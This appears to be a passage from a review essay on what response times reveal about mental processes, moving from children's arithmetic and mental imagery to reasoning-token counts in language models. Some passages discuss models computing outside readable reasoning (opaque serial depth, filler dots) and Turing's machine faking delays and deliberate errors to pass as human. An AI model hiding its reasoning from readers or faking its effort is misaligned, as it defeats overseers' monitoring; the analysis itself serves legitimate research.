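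Some of the slow answers may have come from ordinary counting. The students described their methods only after they had solved each sum six times, so a student who counted in the early rounds could have learned the answer by the end and truthfully reported remembering it. Chen and Campbell point out that the 51 students were surprisingly slow for people who remembered everything, averaging 821 milliseconds on the twelve smallest sums that aren't ties, compared with 729 for 100 people in two other studies. As in Groen and Parkman's mixture, a modest share of slow trials could steepen the slope, probably more in students with weaker working memory.

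The most important objection is that recall alone can produce almost the same times. Chen and Campbell used a computer model that Campbell had built in 1995 from his account of interference. In the model, competing facts suppress each other over repeated cycles until one is active enough to count as the answer, and the number of cycles stands for the response time. The strength of the competition depends partly on how similar the answers are, which the model calculates as

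similarity = log(*L* / (*L* − *S*))

where *L* is the larger answer and *S* the smaller. With base-10 logarithms, the similarity of 3 and 4 is 0.60 and that of 8 and 9 is 0.95. Larger sums therefore need more cycles.

Chen and Campbell extended the model to sums with 1, which the original had left out, and gave the smallest sums no special treatment. The model's number of cycles correlated at 0.964 with the Geneva students' times on the twelve sums. The model has no counting process, so a nearly straight rise in time with the sum isn't evidence of counting. However, it doesn't reproduce the general advantage of sums with 1, so those sums are a problem for both the retrieval and counting accounts.

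The model can't easily explain a slope that stops at 4, but Chen and Campbell denied that the slope stops there. They excluded sums with 1, ties, and sums to 9 and 10, and found that times rose in an almost perfectly straight line as the sum increased from 5 to 8, by 45 milliseconds per unit. That range includes 2 + 6 and 3 + 5, which should be beyond the fast procedure. They excluded sums to 10 because these have long been known to be easy, and suggested that sums to 9 might benefit from being close to 10.

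In their 2020 reply, Thevenot and Barrouillet objected that the boundary disappears only because of these exclusions. The Geneva students were no faster on sums to 10 than on sums to 9. They were much slower on sums to 11, which should also be fast if being close to 10 helps. With only the sums to 10 removed, the slope for sums with a number above 4 was still just 1 millisecond. The interference model predicts a clear slope for these sums, so at best it accounts for part of the data. This criticism is fair, but it depends on a flat stretch that covers only the sums from 7 to 10. A theory of recall could also explain it if people happen to know some of those facts especially well.

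### Looking for the boundary in the brain

Brain imaging can also be used to look for a boundary at 4. If adults remember the answers that children count out, the brain regions that are more active for larger sums should change with age. If adults still count, but faster, they should use the same regions as children, though only for numbers up to 4. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, tested this with 128 people: 31 children aged 8 or 9, two groups of older children and teenagers, and 40 adults. Participants solved sums up to 10 silently in a scanner and pressed a button when they had the answer.

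The youngest children probably still counted on many trials. For sums with numbers up to 4, they took 264 milliseconds longer to answer aloud for each unit increase in the smaller number. Activity rose with the sum in three regions of their brains, including part of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove near the top of the brain that is important for processing numbers. In the older groups, activity in these regions still rose with the sum when both numbers were 4 or less, but the researchers found no reliable rise when one number was 5 or more. In part of the intraparietal sulcus, the rise for sums with numbers up to 4 became steeper with age, even as the extra response time per unit shrank.

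This is the best evidence so far for a difference between the two kinds of sum, which the interference model doesn't predict, but it isn't strong. In adults, the direct comparison between the two kinds was significant in only one of the three regions. The study found no rise for larger numbers but may have missed one, particularly if people used several methods on those sums. Brain activity is also only indirect evidence of counting. Some of the 8- and 9-year-olds must already have memorized many answers, although the researchers argue that memory is unlikely to explain a rise that grows with age.

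The response times from the same study don't show the boundary. After the researchers removed ties and problems that total 10, adults' spoken answers slowed by 59 milliseconds per unit for problems with numbers up to 4 and by 67 for problems with a larger number. This seems to support Chen and Campbell, but the researchers kept problems with a 1, which some earlier analyses left out. Among problems with a number above 4, all those that total 6 include a 1, but only a quarter of those that total 9 do. Adding 1 is fast, so the falling share of these problems could produce some of the slope.

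### Does practice carry over?

Counting and recall differ most clearly in what they predict for sums that people haven't just practised. In the procedure that Uittenhove and colleagues describe, people step through the numbers from 1 to 7 for 4 + 3, and from 1 to 5 for 3 + 2. If people count this way, practice on 4 + 3 should also make 3 + 2 faster, but it shouldn't if they have stored the two answers separately. This is close to the sharper test that Logan's letters lacked, because the new problem reuses steps that people have practised.

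Chen and Campbell describe several experiments of this kind. In the first, which Campbell and Leah Beech published in 2014, students in Saskatchewan practised some small sums and then solved others. Practice didn't make them faster on the other sums, even those with 1, which would need the least counting. But practising some sums with 0 did make them faster on different sums with 0, presumably because one rule covers them all. Practice also carried over in alphabet arithmetic, with problems such as B + 5 = G, where people do count. So this kind of experiment can detect a shared procedure when people use one.

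The alphabet result also suggests that practice speeds up counting itself, contrary to Logan's assumption that the procedure stays fixed. This is compatible with the results of his thirteenth session, because people may count faster at first and later stop counting on the problems whose answers they have learned.

A defender of fast counting could reply that adults have already practised small sums so much that counting can't get any faster. Chen and Campbell answer that there is room to improve, since people are faster even on sums with 1 when the same sum comes up again. But seeing the same digits twice could help people read them faster without changing how they add. The sums with 0 are a better answer, because adults know these very well too, and practice on some of them still carried over to others.

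In a 2015 study by Arthur Baroody and colleagues, young children who weren't yet fluent at adding 1 practised some of these sums and then did better on new ones. The adults in Saskatchewan showed no such benefit, as one would expect if people start with a rule and later store the individual answers.

Practising one problem can also slow people down on another. After practising 3 + 4, people are slower at 3 × 4, apparently because recalling one fact suppresses a competing one. Practising sums with 1 also slows the matching multiplications, but practising sums with 0 doesn't. This again suggests that adults have stored sums such as 6 + 1 as separate facts.

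Showing people the operation sign early turned out to be a poor way to tell retrieval from computation. Michel Fayol and Thevenot found in 2012 that adults added and subtracted 40–60 milliseconds faster when the sign appeared 150 milliseconds before the numbers, but multiplied no faster. They took this as evidence that people had started a procedure for adding. Chen and Campbell later tested 144 adults and found the same benefit for multiplication and for ties such as 4 + 4, which both sides of the debate think people mostly answer from memory.

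Thevenot and Barrouillet's reply doesn't discuss the experiments on practice. Baroody argues in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)* that the evidence for recall is not clear-cut. In 1983, Baroody suggested that people become fluent because their procedures speed up, not because they memorise every fact.

For small sums, a slope of 20 to 50 milliseconds could reflect recall with interference, very fast counting, or a mixture of recall and slow counting. Whether practice carries over to new sums is more informative than speed, and so far it favours recall for most small sums. But the slopes that started the dispute came from students in France and Geneva, while the practice experiments mostly tested students in Canada, and these groups may add differently. A more direct comparison would test whether practice carries over in students who have a clear slope on the smallest sums.

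## Can different mental processes produce the same response times?

Campbell's computer model of recall produced a nearly straight rise in response time without counting anything. Around 1970, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend had shown that two quite different processes can produce exactly the same response times in experiments like Sternberg's. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) explains why the straight line in those experiments doesn't show that people compare digits in memory one at a time, as it had seemed to.

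A *serial* process finishes one item before it starts the next. A *parallel* process works on all the items at once, though it may finish them at different times. Suppose a serial process checks 25 items per second on average, and the time for each item varies at random with an exponential distribution, so the chance of finishing in the next millisecond stays the same however long the process has worked on the item. Each item then takes 40 milliseconds on average, and *n* items take an average of 40*n* milliseconds.

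Now suppose a parallel process also has a total rate of 25 items per second, but shares it equally among the unfinished items. With three items, each has a rate of 25/3 per second. When one finishes, the other two have a rate of 12.5 each, and the last item then gets the full 25. The total rate is always 25, so each successive finish takes another 40 milliseconds on average. All three items therefore take an average of 120 milliseconds, the same as for the serial process.

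Both processes therefore add 40 milliseconds per item. Their response times also have the same spread and shape, because every gap between one finish and the next has the same exponential distribution, so no analysis of the total times could tell the processes apart. But 40 milliseconds is the average time for one comparison only in the serial process. In the parallel process with three items, a comparison takes 80 milliseconds on average, since the three finish after an average of 40, 80 and 120 milliseconds.

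Sternberg had ruled out parallel processes in which each item is processed at the same rate however many others there are. If that rate is 25 per second, the average times to finish one, two, three and four items are 40, 60, 73 and 83 milliseconds, which form a flattening curve instead of a straight line. His argument doesn't apply to parallel processes with a limited total capacity. According to Townsend, a straight rise indicates first of all that capacity is limited. The process may be serial, or several items may share the same resources. A flat profile is often much stronger evidence for a parallel process than a rising profile is for a serial one.

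Many psychologists continued to infer serial processing from straight-line graphs of response time. Some defended this as the simpler assumption, or as a convention. Townsend objected that people soon forget it is only a convention, and that better experiments were available.

### Slowing two items at once

The most developed of these experiments belong to *systems factorial technology*, a set of methods that Townsend and others built up over several decades. Instead of changing how many items there are, the experimenter changes how hard each one is. Fific (2014), in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, sets out the minimum design. For two items, the experimenter needs one way to slow the processing of the first item and another way to slow the second, such as dimming the item on the left or the one on the right. People then do the task in all four combinations, and the experimenter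 calculates

contrast = *T*(both slow) − *T*(only first slow) − *T*(only second slow) + *T*(neither slow)

where *T* is the average response time. If people process the items one after the other, the two delays add up and the contrast is zero. If they process both at once and must finish both, the delays partly overlap and the contrast is negative. If they can answer as soon as either item is finished, slowing one item matters less because the other may finish first, and the contrast is positive.

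The earlier example shows what the contrast can do and where it fails. Suppose an easy item takes 40 milliseconds on average when it is alone and a hard one takes 80:

| Task and process | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must finish both: serial | 80 | 120 | 160 | 0 |
| Must finish both: parallel, full rate for each | 60 | 93.3 | 120 | −6.7 |
| Must finish both: parallel, shared rate | 80 | 120 | 160 | 0 |
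| Can stop after one: serial | 40 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Can stop after one: parallel, full rate for each | 20 | 26.7 | 40 | +6.7 |
| Can stop after one: parallel, shared rate | 40 | 53.3 | 80 | +13.3 |

When people must finish both items, the contrast can distinguish a serial process from a parallel one that works on each item at a full rate, but not from one that shares its rate between the items. In the shared process, a hard item uses capacity for longer and so delays the other item. This violates *selective influence*, the assumption that each manipulation affects only one process. If people can stop after one item, the contrast is positive for the shared process and still zero for the serial one. Sharing doesn't violate the assumption in this task because a hard item changes the other item's rate only after one of them is finished, when people can already respond.

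The method also uses the whole distribution of response times, which can distinguish processes that have the same average contrast. At each moment, the experimenter takes the proportion of trials that people haven't yet answered and calculates the same contrast from the four proportions. For a serial process that can stop after one item, the contrast is zero throughout, while for one that must finish both, it is negative at early times and positive at later ones, so it also averages to zero.

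Besides selective influence, the method assumes that the hard version of an item delays responses across the whole distribution, and that people process the items the same way in all four conditions. It also needs a separate manipulation for each process and a condition for every combination of easy and hard versions, so *n* processes require 2*ⁿ* conditions. Six digits, the most Sternberg used, would need 64. Fific adds that researchers should analyse each person separately, because people may use different methods.

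Other designs rely on errors. If people have 200 milliseconds to look at five items, a serial process can spend only about 40 milliseconds on each, while a parallel process can spend all 200 on each. Showing each item for its own 200 milliseconds should therefore improve accuracy if the process is serial, but not if it is parallel and handles every item at its full rate. Townsend reports that two studies from around 1970 supported parallel processing by this test. An improvement in accuracy would be weaker evidence for serial processing, because a parallel process that divides its rate among the items would also be less accurate when all five appear together.

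In a further test, researchers interrupt the process and ask for a second guess about each item. A strictly serial process can have at most one item half-finished when it stops, while a parallel process can have several, and this affects how good the second guesses are. However, a process that switches quickly between items would also leave several half-finished.

### A speck flying across an island

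In Townsend's example, the two processes happen to have the same mathematics. People might also reproduce the timing of a process because they know how long it should take. Psychologists and philosophers debated this possibility for decades as part of a dispute over whether mental images are like pictures.

In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978) had 11 students memorise the map of an invented island with seven places, including a hut, a tree and a well. The students redrew the map until every place was within 0.64 cm of its correct position. On each trial, a student pictured the map, focused on one place and heard a word. If the word named another place on the map, the student imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. The seven places made 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. The average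 response time rose linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97.

Kosslyn and colleagues concluded from students' scans of a memorized map that mental images preserve distance, and that people take longer to scan further across them. Another 11 students learned the same map but only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second item in each pair was on it. Their response times had almost no relation to distance (a correlation of 0.09). If the first group had been searching a list in which distant places were further apart, distance should have affected the second group's times too.

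The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied that the first group may just have followed the instructions. People know that a speck takes longer to fly further, so they let more time pass when they imagine a longer flight. Pylyshyn called this *tacit knowledge*, which people can use without being able to state it. His account also explains the second group, because nobody asked those students to imagine a journey.

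Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, illustrates the point with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain pattern. This happens because the box sends English words in Morse code, and English spelling mostly puts *i* before *e* except after *c*. Someone could study the wiring for years without discovering this, and the same wiring could send words that follow a different spelling rule. Pylyshyn argued that scanning times likewise reflect what people know about the world they imagine rather than how the mind stores images.

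Pylyshyn's test was whether changing people's beliefs or goals changes the pattern of response times in a way that makes sense given those beliefs and goals. In 1981, he argued that the times people take to scan a mental image pass this test because they depend on the instructions and the exact task. In one experiment, people imagined a light going off at one place on a map and another coming on elsewhere. Their times didn't increase with distance, presumably because they knew that nothing had to travel between the lights.

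Tacit knowledge can explain the original result only if people know roughly how long the scans should take. Mitchell and Richman tested this in 1980 by asking people to predict, without scanning, how long it would take to scan between places on the map. The predicted times rose with distance, much as the measured times had. So people could have produced the original result from what they knew, although this doesn't show that they did. Kosslyn and colleagues had reported that none of their students suspected the hypothesis, but people might use tacit knowledge without guessing the hypothesis.

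Later experiments tried to remove the influence of expectations. In 1985, Pierre Jolicoeur and Kosslyn led the people running the sessions to expect a different pattern of results, and response times still rose in a straight line with distance. This is evidence that hints from the experimenter did not cause the pattern, but participants would still have had their own knowledge of how things move.

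Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker published an experiment in 1982 that is harder to explain away. People saw a few dots, which disappeared, and then an arrow. They had to say whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been. Nobody told them to form an image or scan it, yet they took longer when the dot had been further from the arrow. Pylyshyn explains experiments of this kind by proposing that people project what they remember onto a surface they can see. In his account, their attention then moves across a real distance, so the response times don't show that the image itself contains distances.

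Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge isn't a complete explanation, and that settling the dispute requires knowledge about the brain. Finke and Pinker's result makes it unlikely that people were only acting out a journey in every scanning experiment. But a closer fit between time and distance in the island task wouldn't have helped rule out imitation, because a person who imitates a scan well should produce the same straight line as one who performs it.

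### Same answers, same times, different program

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* includes another delay that could mislead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. When the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. A person adding column by column would get the respondent's answer by forgetting to carry a 1 into the hundreds.

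The interrogator might conclude that a person had done the sum by hand. But a computer could work out the answer at once, change a digit and wait before replying. A language model might similarly learn to imitate the length of a reasoning trace. Turing suggests later in the paper that a machine might make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy doesn't reveal that it is a machine.

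Pylyshyn called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, made up of the same basic operations. The five ways of counting that Suppes and Groen described are only weakly equivalent, because they give the same answers, such as 8 for 2 + 6, but take different steps.

Pylyshyn thought response times could provide evidence of strong equivalence. If two systems carry out the same steps using the same basic operations, the problems that take one longer should take the other longer, and by the same relative amounts. So a mismatch is evidence that their algorithms differ. Groen and Parkman used this kind of evidence to choose the min model. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, calls it relative-complexity evidence and discusses it alongside evidence from errors and intermediate states.

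A match in response times is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because different processes can take the same amount of time. A program could look up the answer to 2 + 6, wait 410 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number and then print 8. It would give the same answers as a first grader who counts up from the larger number, and its response times would rise with the same slope, but it would never count. Pylyshyn explains the island experiment in a similar way, saying that people know how long something should take and respond after that much time.

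It is also hard to infer the steps of a process from its response times. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that neither processing times nor people's own reports can help choose between computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. This may be too strong, since the self-reports and response times in Siegler's work supported each other without any evidence from the brain. But even the min model assumes that each count takes about the same time, which the algorithm doesn't guarantee.

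The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour can't even settle whether people store pictures or descriptions. Take any theory in which a process *P* acts on mental pictures, and let *f* translate each picture into its own unique description. A rival theory can then say that people store descriptions and use a different process:

*P*′(*d*) = *f*(*P*(*f*⁻¹(*d*)))

The new process turns the description *d* back into a picture, does whatever *P* would have done and translates the result into a description, so its result always matches that of *P*. Its times can match too, if the translation takes a constant time or the other steps are fast enough to make up for it. Anderson allowed that evidence from the brain, or a preference for simpler theories, might still favour one theory over the other.

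The island is a simpler example of two representations that predict the same times. In a picture theory, the speck might move across an inner map one centimetre per step. In a description theory, people might store the places as pairs of numbers and change the speck's position by one centimetre per step until it reaches the target. Both theories predict eight steps for places eight centimetres apart.

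Pylyshyn answered that Anderson had shown only weak equivalence. The rival process carries out the original process as one of its parts, so it is hardly an alternative. Its times match only because the theorist has set the speed of each operation to produce that result. Pylyshyn wanted theorists to fix the basic operations independently and use the same ones to explain many tasks. In the description theory of the island, for example, people could go straight to the second pair of numbers, so the theory needs some other reason for the eight steps.

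This demand is also a problem for picture theories. If the inner map is a literal surface in the brain, the speck has to cross the space between two places. But if the map only behaves like a space, Pylyshyn argued, theorists can give it any properties they like, so it explains nothing. Pylyshyn (1979) made a related point about mental rotation, in which people take longer to compare two shapes when they would have to turn one further to match the other. He thought it would be easy to devise a model that used descriptions and produced the same times. So Anderson and Pylyshyn both denied that response times alone can identify a representation, but they disagreed about whether adding independent limits on the basic operations would be enough to identify it.

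### Slow because the options are close

Response times can also mislead even without imitation. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive decisions from slow, deliberate ones, and some have concluded that a choice made quickly must have been made by intuition. This is a *reverse inference*, which reasons from an effect back to one of its possible causes. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) argue in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that it ignores another common cause of slow decisions, which is that people take longer to choose between options they like about equally.

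Their main target was a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. Each person in a group of four received 40 units of money and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each unit contributed paid half a unit to everyone in the group. People who decided faster contributed more, which the researchers took as a sign that people are more cooperative when they rely on intuition than when they deliberate.

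If speed depends on how close the options are, then the more attractive choice should usually be the faster one, whether it is generous or selfish. Krajbich and colleagues tested this by changing how much the pot paid. They analysed decisions from 175 students in Zurich, each of whom decided once at each of three levels:

| Paid to each person per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
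|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the 2012 study) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half gave less than the slower half when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap, with no reliable difference at the original level. If fast decisions came from an intuition to cooperate, the faster half should have given more at all three levels. The rules and the way of answering stayed the same, so the reversal is good evidence that the speed of a choice depended on how attractive it was.

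Krajbich and colleagues also created an apparent effect by leaving out data. In an earlier experiment, 41 people had each made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger or equal sum later. Choices of the immediate money were not reliably faster. When the researchers kept only 140 trials per person, on which the immediate money should have been attractive to a typical person, the immediate choices were faster by about 105 milliseconds. This difference, which could have been mistaken for evidence that impatience is intuitive, disappeared once the researchers took into account how strongly each person preferred one option to the other.

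Rand himself came to a similar view of response times in these games. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (2015), Evans, Dillon and Rand argue that the times reflect conflict between the options, and report that people took longer over intermediate contributions than over extreme ones. Intuition may still favour cooperation. Krajbich and colleagues point out that their own results don't address that question, and that experiments using time pressure test it in a different way.

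Response times could also mislead researchers studying planning when the options are closely matched. A person may take longer to choose between two plans that look almost equally good, even without considering a third. The experimenter could mistake the extra time for a longer search unless the experiment varies the number of plans separately from how close they seem in quality.

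## What measures processing cost in a language model?

Researchers usually compare a person's response time with the number of reasoning tokens a language model generates, rather than with the time the model takes to answer. Generating each token takes one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work the pass can do in sequence. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has 36 layers, so a hundred tokens allow up to 3,600 layers of work in sequence, as long as each token carries forward what the next step needs.

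Long sequences matter when each step depends on the one before, as in search. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised model allowed to write *t* tokens can do any computation that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, can do in *t* steps.

This reasoning applies to models that write one token at a time. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines a model's *opaque serial depth* as the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through a readable intermediate result. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates this depth for a Google model that revises a whole stretch of text over up to 48 rounds. If the unfinished drafts are unreadable, the upper bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for the matching ordinary model. If people can read the drafts, the bound is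 1.1 times the ordinary model's figure. The length of the finished text is therefore a poor guide to how much sequential work the model did. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers a definition that also counts a model as deep if it feeds unread internal states back into itself.

### Seconds, prices and other models' tokens

The time a model takes depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using the model. A company can change a model's price without changing the model. Token counts avoid both problems, but counts from different models aren't interchangeable.

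Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 25 models puzzles that describe several people, list changes that apply only to people who meet certain conditions, and ask about one person at the end. They measured the work in each puzzle by counting the conditions to check and the changes to that person. The most concise model wrote 13.7 tokens per unit of work and the least concise wrote 127, so a thousand tokens could represent 73 units of work in one model and 8 in another. Accuracy doesn't explain such differences. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 76% and 75% of the puzzles right, but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini 14,416.

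Token counts don't convert directly into seconds either. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a comparison in which models of the same size and similar accuracy differed by up to 3.3 times in tokens and 5 times in delay. Kaiser and colleagues also warn that token counts don't measure how much arithmetic a model does or how much energy it uses. Even within one model, a late token usually takes more arithmetic than an early one because the model has more preceding text to take into account.

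A token count is therefore best treated as a count of forward passes, and the safest comparison is between easier and harder problems for the same model at the same settings. The pattern can still hold when the settings change. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), token counts from GPT-OSS-20B correlated with people's response times about equally at the low and high effort settings (0.34 and 0.30).

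### What a model can do before it writes anything

If a model answers every problem in a set in the same small number of tokens, it may have stored the answers or worked them out within a single forward pass. A pass can combine many parts of the input at once and take a few steps in sequence, one layer after another. For example, a model that immediately gives 80 as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon may have recalled 74 and 6 and added them.

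Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured how much models can do in this way. Each model saw ten solved examples and then a new problem, with the instruction to answer immediately with just a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for reasoning. Some of the problems were randomly generated expressions such as

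(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down to a whole number. The result is 2,034, and five of the six operations must happen one after another. Claude Opus 4.5 got 47% of these problems right. It can't have stored the answers, because even the shortest expressions contain six numbers between −99 and 99, which allows more than 60 trillion combinations before counting the choice of operations.

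Greenblatt also used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them without written reasoning and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens before answering. Greenblatt then estimated a *time horizon*, the human working time of problems that a model solves half the time. Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes for a strong high-school student when the prompt contained the problem five times in a row. One of these problems is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105). The times are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated them.

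Greenblatt assembled this set because Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right on the better-known sets without reasoning, and its accuracy there was unrelated to how hard the problems were. On the new set, accuracy fell smoothly as problems got harder. When the experimenter fixes the number of tokens, difficulty can affect only the error rate, so the flat accuracy on the better-known sets suggests that the model remembered the answers.

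Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers. GPT-5.5 got nearly everything right with no written reasoning, including 98.5% of the multiplications. A complete table of those products would need 81 million entries, or about half that if order is ignored, so GPT-5.5 probably computes most of them.

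Models may also skip steps when they do write. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) finds that GPT-6 Astra handles elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. The evidence is indirect because OpenAI hides the model's own reasoning, so the researchers studied reasoning they induced it to write elsewhere. If the finding is right, a shallow slope in a newer model may mean that it fits more steps into each pass, not that it has stored more answers.

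### Thinking in dots

Extra tokens can improve a model's answers even when the tokens mean nothing. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) showed that specially trained small models could use *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots, in place of written reasoning on certain tasks. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it.

Filler now helps some models. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 rose from 47% to 59% on the arithmetic when the numbers from 1 to 100 came between the problem and the answer. On the competition problems it rose from 45% to about 51%, whether the filler was counting, dots or imitation Latin. Repeating the problem helped just as much, and Greenblatt estimated that repeats lengthen a model's time horizon by about 30%. Gemini 3 Pro, however, fell from 53% to 32% on the arithmetic with filler, although it improved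 with repeats.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to find out what happens at the filler dots. One task was to solve a small system of equations, such as finding 3*da* − 79 given *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

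The researchers could read intermediate values such as 81 from the models' internal states at the dots. They took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, and copied the internal states at the dots from one problem into the other. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other problem's answer. So the answer depends partly on what the model computes at the dots.

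Filler dots give a model more room to work in parallel, but they don't let it work through a longer chain of steps. When a model writes "81", the next pass can start from 81 at its lowest layer. A dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so it brings no new result to the lowest layer, and the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps. The readings from DeepSeek V3 fit this explanation. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as without filler, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

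A token count gives only an upper limit on how many steps a model took in sequence. A model that writes a hundred words of reasoning may build a long chain of results, but if it writes a hundred dots instead, the chain can be no longer than in a single pass. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words, it usually wrote the filler itself, and its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens.

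### The layer at which a prediction settles

Some tokens may take more work than others, even though each takes one pass. A model normally uses only its top layer to predict the next token, but researchers can apply the same final calculation to a lower layer and see what it would have predicted from there. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use this to measure how late each prediction settles. They compare each layer's probabilities with those of the top layer, using a measure of difference that is zero when the two are identical. A prediction settles at the first layer where the difference is 0.5 or less. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% (layer 31 or later in GPT-OSS-120B), they call the token a *deep-thinking token*. Then

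deep-thinking ratio = deep-thinking tokens / all tokens

In one response, words such as "and" and "is" settled at early layers, while whatever followed "+" or "=" settled at later ones. The final answer, 13, settled at lower layers when it was repeated, as expected if the model was by then copying it.

Chen and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of a set of hard maths and science questions from eight versions of reasoning models. They sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and compared the groups' accuracy. The average correlation was 0.69. For token counts it was −0.59, meaning that longer answers were more often wrong. (A correlation over only five points can easily be large.)

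The ratio may help pick out correct answers, but it doesn't measure total effort. On one geometry problem, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a correct answer of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0% and a wrong one of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%. The wrong answer had the lower ratio but contained over five times as many deep-thinking tokens, about 3,850 compared with 710. The ratio also falls when the same model runs at a higher effort setting, even though it then writes more and answers more questions correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model spreads its work over more tokens, and they warn against comparing ratios across models or settings.

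They also did not test whether the ratio rises with the number of steps in a problem, which a cost profile requires. A prediction might settle late because it takes several steps to compute, or because two possible words are almost equally good. The second possibility resembles Krajbich and colleagues' objection to treating slow choices as deliberate.

### The fewest tokens a problem needs

Models often write more than they need to, so their token counts don't show how much a problem requires. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove minimum token counts for an idealised model in which only a limited amount of information can reach each new token. Cut the text at any point into a first part and a second part. Only two things can cross the cut:

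- a summary of the first part, *a* bits long, which the model computes without seeing the second part;
- up to *b* tokens from the first part, which the model can pick after seeing the second part.

The idealised model can do any calculation with this information, but it must get the right answer wherever the cut falls. A problem is easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length. For example, it is easy to tell whether a list contains an even number of 1s, because one bit can record whether the number in the first part is even. It is harder to tell whether a list has more 1s than 0s, because the summary must record how far ahead the 1s are, which takes more bits as the list grows.

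With a fixed *a* and *b*, the idealised model can still solve the harder problems by writing intermediate results. The table shows how the number of tokens it needs grows:

| Task | Question | At least in proportion to | Known to be enough, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Does a list of *n* digits have more 1s than 0s? | *n* | *n* log *n* |
| Triplet matching | Do any two of *n* numbers, added to the last one, give a multiple of *m*? | *n* | *n* |
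| Graph reachability | Do one-way links lead from one point to another? | number of links | square of the number of points |
| Pointer chasing | Where does a chain of *k* pointers end? | not proved | *k* |

The proof for majority has four steps:

1. Suppose a model solves majority with a number of tokens that grows more slowly than *n*.
2. At each step, the model can pick at most *b* tokens from the first part. If the list is long enough, one can construct many lists that have the same digits in every place the model would look. These shared digits include as many 1s as 0s, so they don't affect the answer.
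3. The lists differ elsewhere in their first parts. If there are more lists than possible summaries, at least two lists have the same summary.
4. Give those two lists the same second part, chosen so that only one of them has more 1s than 0s. The model has identical information about both, so it writes the same tokens for both and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

If the summary is a single bit, three lists are enough. Besides the shared digits, their first parts contain 111, 011 and 001. Two of the lists must have the same summary. If those are 111 and 011, adding 001 to each gives the first list four 1s and two 0s, and the second three of each. A suitable ending exists for the other pairs too.

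The proof shows how the minimum number of tokens grows with the length of the list, but that minimum is very low for lists of ordinary length. In Tomlinson and colleagues' construction, it is roughly *n* / (2²ᵃ⁺² × *b*) for a list of *n* digits. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, that is six tokens for 102 digits. With a ten-bit summary (*a* = 10) and the same *b*, the list needs over four million digits before the minimum reaches one token. The proof doesn't give *a* or *b* for any real model, so it can't be used to calculate how many tokens a particular model needs for a particular list.

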